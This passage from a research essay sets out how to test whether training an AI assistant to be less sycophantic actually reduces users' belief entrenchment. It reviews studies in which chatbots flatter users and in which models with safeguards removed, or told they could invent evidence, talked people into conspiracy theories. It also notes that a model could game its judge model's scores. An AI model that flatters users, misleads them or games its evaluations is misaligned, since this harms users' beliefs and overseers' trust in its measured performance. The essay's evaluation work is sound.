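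*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used a statistical model with a separate baseline for each topic, which accounts for some topics producing more change than others under every condition. To support a claim about new topics, the analysis would also have to allow the effect of training to differ between topics.

Participants could also meet different models on different topics, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where everyone experienced all three conditions. This design needs fewer participants, because each serves as her own comparison. But someone who hears good counterarguments from the trained model may start looking for them when she talks to the unmodified one, which would make the two models' effects look more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this. The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.18 standard deviations in the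 first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, which was not a significant difference. Keeping each person with one model is still safer, because the trained model is supposed to change how people handle evidence.

### Checking that the replies changed

The trial should also test whether the trained model wrote different replies. If it didn't, a difference in beliefs is probably due to chance. If the replies changed as intended and beliefs didn't, the developer has changed the wrong feature of the replies.

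Conlon and Schwardmann's method would suit this check well. They listed 201 considerations across their thirty tasks, noted which decision each one favoured, and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. Human assistants rated a random subset of conversations, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's.

An assistant's later replies depend partly on what the user has written. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also rated the assistant's first replies, which participants couldn't influence because the opening messages were standard. The ordinary assistant was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning in first replies, and 29 points more likely over whole conversations. The developer should rate both first replies and whole conversations for the unmodified and trained models.

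The judge has to be a model that played no part in training. A model trained on one judge's scores may have learned which phrases that judge rates as balanced, and could score better without choosing evidence more fairly. A judge from another developer is less likely to have the same weaknesses, although similar training data could give it some of them. People should also rate a sample of replies, and neither they nor the judge should be told which model wrote each reply.

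### Checking that the assistant is still helpful

A model could reduce entrenchment by becoming vague, so the trial needs to show that the model is still helpful. A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out a loss of helpfulness larger than a margin that the developer chose in advance. Finding no significant loss isn't enough, because a small trial could miss a serious one.

Suppose people score helpfulness from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the developer will accept a loss of at most 0.3. The trained model scores 0.1 lower than the unmodified one. With 250 people per group, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.45 to +0.25. The loss isn't statistically significant, but it could be larger than 0.3, so the model fails the test. With 1,000 per group, the interval runs from −0.28 to +0.08, and the model passes.

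The trial should measure helpfulness by both users' ratings and their performance, such as how well they answer factual questions about the topic after the chat. Ratings alone aren't enough because people may mark an assistant down for disagreeing with them. They don't always prefer more flattery, though: Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the amplified model as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The trained model should pass the test on both measures.

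### Testing for equivalence to no chat

To claim that training eliminated entrenchment, the developer has to show that the trained model's effect is equivalent to that of no chat, within a margin such as 2.5 points in either direction. With that margin, the trained model passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its difference from no chat lies entirely between −2.5 and +2.5. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent level.

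If the two groups' true averages are equal, about 1,100 people per group give an 80 per cent chance of passing. With a margin of 1 point, the trial would need almost 7,000 per group. In the invented results, the trained model reduced entrenchment but didn't eliminate it. Its group averaged 2.5 points more than the no-chat group, so the model wouldn't pass.

The equivalence margin has to be well below the baseline effect, or the unmodified model could pass too. It should also be a fixed number of points. Batista and Griffiths set theirs at half the standard deviation of the default group's changes, which came to 11.3 points. A margin set this way grows when the ratings are noisier, so larger effects can count as equivalent to zero.

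### What each result would permit

In the table below, "clearly" means that the 95 per cent interval excludes zero. More than one row can apply to the same trial.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The unmodified model's shift is not clearly above the no-chat group's | The trial found no entrenchment to reduce, whatever the trained model did |
| The unmodified model's shift is clearly above no chat, and the trained model's is clearly below the unmodified model's | Training reduced entrenchment on topics like these |
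| As in the row above, and the trained model is equivalent to no chat | Training eliminated entrenchment, to within the margin |
| The unmodified model's shift is clearly above no chat, but the trained model's is not clearly below the unmodified model's | The trial didn't show a reduction, and a wide interval means that there could still be one |
| As in the row above, and the interval excludes any reduction large enough to matter | Training didn't work well enough to be worth using |
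| The trained model's shift is clearly below the unmodified model's, but equivalent to that of the model with the instruction | Training worked, but the instruction works about as well |
| The trained model's shift is clearly below the no-chat group's | The trained model draws people away from their leanings, which may include correct ones |
| Entrenchment fell, but the trained model failed the helpfulness test | Training reduced entrenchment, possibly at an unacceptable cost |
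| Beliefs differed between the two models, but their replies did not | The difference may be due to chance, and the developer should repeat the trial |

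## Checking that the reduction is the right one and that it lasts

If the trained model passes the trial and its users move less far towards their initial leanings than the unmodified model's users do, they may be weighing the evidence better. But their signed shift would also fall if the model made them doubt everything, contradicted whatever they said, or persuaded them of its own opinion. The developer has to rule out these alternatives, and then test whether the improvement lasts in ordinary use.

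### Four ways to get the same reduction

Splitting the results by whether users started out right removes some of the ambiguity, and splitting them again by whether the model is right also helps. Before the trial, researchers can record the model's answer to each claim when nobody has stated an opinion, and choose claims so that the model gets about half of them wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show signed shifts, in points, compared with no chat. Each of the four middle columns covers a quarter of the users.

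| Model | User right, model right | User wrong, model right | User right, model wrong | User wrong, model wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Improves users' reasoning | +4 | −8 | +4 | −8 | −2 |
| Persuades users of its own view | +4 | −8 | −8 | +4 | −2 |
| Spreads general doubt | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Contradicts users | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

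All four trained models lower the average by 6 points. But only the one that improves reasoning brings users closer to the truth on average, also by 6 points. For the other three, gains among some users cancel out losses among others.

Persuasion and better reasoning look different only on claims that the model gets wrong, where persuasion pulls users who were right towards the model's mistake. Real results will be less tidy than the table, because a model's honest mistakes will mislead some careful users too.

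General doubt and contradiction have the same effect in the table, so researchers need another test to tell them apart. They could ask a random half of the participants to ask the question neutrally, without giving their opinion. A model that spreads doubt would still make these participants less sure, but a model that contradicts users would have no opinion to contradict. The paired-stance test also helps distinguish the two, because a contradicting model gives the supporter of later school starts mostly unfavourable studies and the sceptic mostly favourable ones, while a model that spreads doubt gives both parents the same hedges.

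The trial should also include some well-established facts, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. The evidence for these warrants near certainty, so a large fall in users' confidence in them would be a loss even if every contested belief had improved.

An experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a reduction without such tests. Two hundred people each talked to a version of GPT-5.4-mini about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Opinions moved further from neutral in 28.3 per cent of discussions with the ordinary version, and in 19.0 per cent of those with an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

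This could be weaker entrenchment. But participants' confidence also fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 per cent for the ordinary one. Their opinions also shifted towards disagreeing with the proposals, relative to those of the ordinary version's users. The objective version may have given people good reasons to hesitate, criticised whatever they favoured, or been biased towards the status quo. The results fit all three explanations, because the proposals have no known right answers and there was no comparison group that went without the chat.

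### Stating the other side's case

Researchers can also check how well users understand the view they disagree with. After the chat, each participant writes the best case they can for that view. People who hold it then rate the text without knowing who wrote it or which model the writer talked to. Mixing in some texts by real supporters gives the raters a standard for comparison.

If a parent who favours later school starts can explain sceptics' worries about childcare and bus timetables in a way that sceptics accept, she has probably learned something. If she is less sure of her view but can't say why, the model may only have made her doubtful or told her what to think.

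A model that contradicts users could also teach them the opposing case, so participants should write the case for their own side as well as the opposing one. Good replies should improve both texts, or at least not make either one worse. Researchers should collect the texts a few days after the chat, when participants can no longer just repeat the assistant's sentences. The no-chat group has to write both texts too, because some people could already argue both sides.

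A user can do well on this test without changing her mind. Someone who understands the objections and still thinks they are weak isn't necessarily entrenched.

### Chatbots that raise belief in conspiracy theories

A chatbot can change beliefs substantially without making them more accurate. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reported three experiments with 2,724 Americans. An expanded version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), added a fourth, bringing the total to 3,996. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

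The first three experiments used GPT-4o and changed belief by these amounts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version of GPT-4o | Chatbot argued against the theory | Chatbot argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

In the first two rows, the two effects did not differ significantly in size, so a researcher couldn't have told which people were now better informed just from how far they had moved.

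In both of those experiments, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and as containing more new information, when it was promoting the conspiracy theory. The ratings are reversed when all four experiments are pooled, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. Either way, a trial shouldn't use participants' opinion of the arguments as evidence that their beliefs improved.

Telling the model to be accurate reduced its misleading effect by about two thirds. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8 per cent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. But the chatbots could still mislead users with mostly true claims. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, chatbots that promoted a theory raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Checking the trained model's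 replies for false statements therefore can't replace checking whether its users' beliefs became more accurate.

The fourth experiment used newer models, with instructions that allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

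After the misleading conversations, a chatbot corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the misleading conversation, so people could still abandon beliefs they had acquired a few minutes earlier. We can't tell whether being misled had weakened their response to the correction, because nobody received the correction without being misled first. The participants also started out unsure, so we can learn little from these experiments about people who are already convinced.

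### Deliberative polls as a standard

For questions such as whether to raise taxes, researchers can't split users into those who are right and those who are wrong. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing a model's influence with that of a process many people consider fair.

The process is a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. They then survey the same people again. If average support for a proposal rises from 6.0 to 6.8 out of 10, the 0.8-point rise is an estimate of the effect of information and discussion on public opinion.

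DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals on voting reform, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and chatbot behaviour, taken from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters discussed one of the poll topics and the rest discussed travel. For each proposal, the researchers calculated the average change in opinion after the chats and compared it with the change in the original poll.

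The two sets of changes were positively correlated for questions about both US policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no such correlation, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others.

Opinions became more spread out after the chats with the models, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1 points, whereas in the polls on US policy it fell by 0.13. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the chats.

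Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason for the wider spread, but did not test it. Entrenchment by unmodified models would widen the spread, but so could people near the middle of the scale forming an opinion for the first time. The increase was also not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

The main measure would miss entrenchment in some cases. Suppose half of the participants rate a proposal 7 and half rate it 3. A deliberative poll moves them to 6 and 4, and a flattering chatbot moves them to 8 and 2. The average stays at 5 in both cases, so the chatbot's effect on the average matches the poll's exactly. Hewitt and colleagues partly address this by showing that the correlation also holds within groups of people who started with similar attitudes. A correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the shifts, so a model that moved opinion five times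 as far as the polls did could still score well.

A developer could use the benchmark to compare the trained model with the original. If training worked as intended, the correlation with the polls should stay about the same, and the spread of opinions should grow less than with the unmodified one. If the correlation disappears, the trained model may have stopped passing on information that people would find persuasive in a fair discussion.

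### Whether any such standard is neutral

The obvious objection to DeliberationBench is that it depends on the choices of the poll organisers, who decide which proposals to ask about, which experts to invite and what counts as balanced briefing material. Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can make these choices from a "view from nowhere". They also note that the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and that other traditions may judge differently which influences on opinion are desirable.

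Their defence is that people who disagree about tax policy can still agree on a fair way to discuss it. This is plausible for many issues, but people may stop agreeing that the method is fair if they dislike the result. Someone who thinks the invited experts all share a bias will think a model that matches the poll shares it too. But a developer that rejects every outside standard still has to decide what balanced replies look like, and will probably rely on its own staff's judgement. Deliberative polls at least make the choices public and involve ordinary citizens.

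The standard also has practical limits. All the data came from Americans, and the researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. A different sample of citizens might have changed their views differently. A chatbot could also have better information than the poll's experts, and it would then be wrong to penalise it for contradicting them.

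For such reasons, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, advise against training models to match the polls. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning but don't aim for a perfect one. They also note that a model could use bad arguments and still move people in the same direction as a poll.

One plan is to test each new model on simulated users and to run an experiment with people only when the simulation shows something unusual. This would save a lot of money, but if the simulation missed a problem, nobody would run the experiment that could reveal the error. Developers could reduce that risk by also running the human experiment for a few models chosen at random.

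### What a follow-up should measure

A reduction measured minutes after a chat may disappear within days. Researchers should therefore contact all groups again, including the no-chat group, after perhaps a week and a month. The follow-up should record:

- credence in the original claim, split by whether the user started out right
- response to a new piece of evidence
- accuracy on new claims, without any help from an assistant
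- what people do, such as which articles they share
- how much they have used any assistant since, and which one

Behaviour needs to be measured separately from belief because it can change when belief doesn't. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the chat. The chatbots that argued against the theory made participants less willing to share posts supporting it, even when their private belief had not fallen.

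A follow-up to a single chat may need a very large sample. Suppose the unmodified model entrenches beliefs by 5 points and the trained model by 2.5, and both effects shrink to a fifth within a month. Training still halves the effect, but the reduction is now 0.5 points instead of 2.5. Detecting it would take 25 times as many people, or about 25,000 per group. Having people talk to the same model several times a week for a month and measuring their beliefs at the end would be more practical and closer to normal use.

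### A month of help with fake news

The effects of repeated use can differ from those of one conversation. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people in the US and UK for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. The chatbot could search the web and tried to persuade participants of the right answer. Participants then judged new items without help.

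Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items they had discussed by an average of 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on new items at the end of a session was 15.3 points lower in week four than in week zero. Nearly all of the decline was in spotting fakes.

Rani and colleagues conclude that such help may undermine long-term judgement, but their evidence for this is weak. The 15.3-point decline comes from items people judged straight after a long chat, when they may have been tired or bored. Their accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so the study doesn't demonstrate a lasting loss, though a substantial one remains possible. The result does suggest that the chats taught people little they could use later.

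The study's small size also limits what we can conclude. Each person judged only four new items per session in the main comparison, so 15.3 points is about 0.6 of an item per person. The test statistics imply a confidence interval of roughly 7 to 24 points. Of the 105 people who joined, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, and the 67 who remained may have been unusual.

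Most importantly, no group did the same tasks without AI. Such a group might also have got worse, for example because the later items were harder or people stopped trying. A larger study should include that group and another that reads the same facts in an article.

The study does give a good reason to test people without the chatbot's help. Over the month, some participants became more positive about what the AI had taught them, although unassisted accuracy was not improving. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, participants also tended to be slightly worse at detecting fakes while it was helping, but better on their own afterwards. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers tested many of them. If the pattern is real, a trial that ended with the chat could favour the wrong model.

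### Whether users want less agreement

An assistant can reduce entrenchment in ordinary use only if people keep using it. Experiments on whether people prefer sycophantic models seem to conflict, but they compared different levels of sycophancy.

| Experiment | More agreeable model | Less agreeable model | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, live chat | Affirmed users about as often as commercial models do | Disapproved of the user's actions | The more agreeable model scored 9% higher on quality, and users trusted it more and were more willing to return |
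| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary GPT-5.4-mini | Put accuracy before agreement | The ordinary model scored 0.78 points higher on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust, out of 5 |
| Naveed and Fain | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | Ordinary GPT-5.4-mini | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Amplified model | Ordinary assistant | The amplified model scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 on enjoyment, out of 5 |

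Conlon and Schwardmann also let participants choose whether to use the same chatbot again, and implemented that choice for 1 per cent of them. People who had talked to the amplified model were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, a difference that was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Together, the results suggest that people like about as much agreement as ordinary assistants already give them. They rate a model lower when it agrees less than that, but no higher when it agrees more. If so, users would give lower ratings to an ordinary assistant that a developer had trained to be less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's result concerns extra sycophancy, so it doesn't show that users would welcome a reduction.

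The tasks could also explain part of the difference. People deciding about real money probably wanted good advice, while people describing a quarrel may have wanted sympathy.

Users may dislike how a model disagrees rather than the disagreement itself. Few people would enjoy talking to the disapproving model in the quarrels, for example. Naveed and Fain instructed their objective version to stay respectful, but it scored lowest on respect. Their instructions changed both tone and agreement, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A developer could separate them by testing four versions that combine a warm or plain tone with evidence that does or doesn't depend on the user's opinion. If the warm version whose evidence doesn't depend on the user's opinion scores as well as the ordinary assistant, the developer could reduce entrenchment without losing users.

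Ratings also don't measure how many people would leave. Naveed and Fain's participants exchanged about as many messages with the objective version as with the others, but they were paid.

### Leaving, rephrasing and changing settings

A laboratory trial can overstate the reduction because participants have to use the model they are given, while users at home can switch to another if they find the trained assistant annoying. Suppose the unmodified model entrenches beliefs by 5 points and the trained model by 2.5, but a fifth of users leave for a competitor's model that entrenches them by 8. The average effect on the original users is then 3.6 points (0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 8), so the reduction across all of them is 1.4 points instead of 2.5. If 45 per cent left, the reduction would be almost zero.

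The developer would not see this in its own records, because they cover only the users who stayed. If the people who most wanted agreement left first, the remaining users would look even less entrenched than the developer had expected from the trial.

Users who stay can also get the old behaviour back. The parent could write "give me the best arguments for later starts", receive a one-sided answer, and forget that she had asked for one. She could also keep objecting until the assistant gave in. Many assistants let users save standing instructions or choose a personality, and a single request to be supportive could undo much of the training. None of the experiments described so far measured how often people do these things, so we don't know how much of the gain they would remove.

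People also choose what to ask about. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather use their AI chat on the current task or a later one. Participants wanted it more for complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less for moral ones. They did not favour tasks in which the chat pushed people further towards their leanings. If people choose similarly outside the study, they may seek advice mostly where the assistant has something useful to tell them. But participants were choosing between assigned tasks, so we can't infer from their choices how often someone who is angry with her sister will ask a chatbot to take her side.

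### A staged rollout

To measure the effect in ordinary use, a developer can release the trained model in stages and choose at random who gets it first. For example, 1 per cent of accounts might switch in the first week, 10 per cent in the next month, and half after that, while the rest keep the unmodified model. Once an account switches, it should stay on the trained model. People who share an account or work together should switch at the same time where possible, so that they don't compare answers from the two models.

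The early stage is mainly for finding serious problems, such as users losing confidence in well-established facts. At the later stages, the developer can compare how many people leave, how often they demand agreement, which settings they change, and what they believe. The developer should email the belief surveys to everyone assigned to either model who has agreed to take part, so that the surveys also reach people who have stopped using the assistant.

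Many people will ignore the surveys. If users who dislike the trained model are less likely to answer, the results will make the model look better than it is. The developer should therefore report response rates for both groups and pay a random subset of users enough that most of them reply.

The comparison would measure the effect of offering people the trained model, including the effect of some of them leaving or working around it, which is closer to what the developer needs to know than the effect of making people use it. But the effect will be diluted, because most users won't discuss any particular topic. If only one user in ten talks about the topics in the survey, a reduction of 2.5 points among them averages 0.25 points across all users, and detecting that takes about 100,000 people per group. A better method is to recruit people before the rollout begins, ask which questions they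 expect to discuss with the assistant, and survey them about those.

Everyone in a rollout has an assistant, so the rollout lacks a no-chat group. When a developer launches in a new country or adds a feature such as memory, it could partly make up for this by randomly delaying access for some of the people who sign up. But the people waiting could still use a competitor's product.

After the full release, the developer should leave a small random group of users, with their agreement, on the unmodified model for several more months. If the difference between the groups shrinks, the surveys and usage records can help show whether users found ways around the training, moved to other assistants, or forgot what they had discussed.
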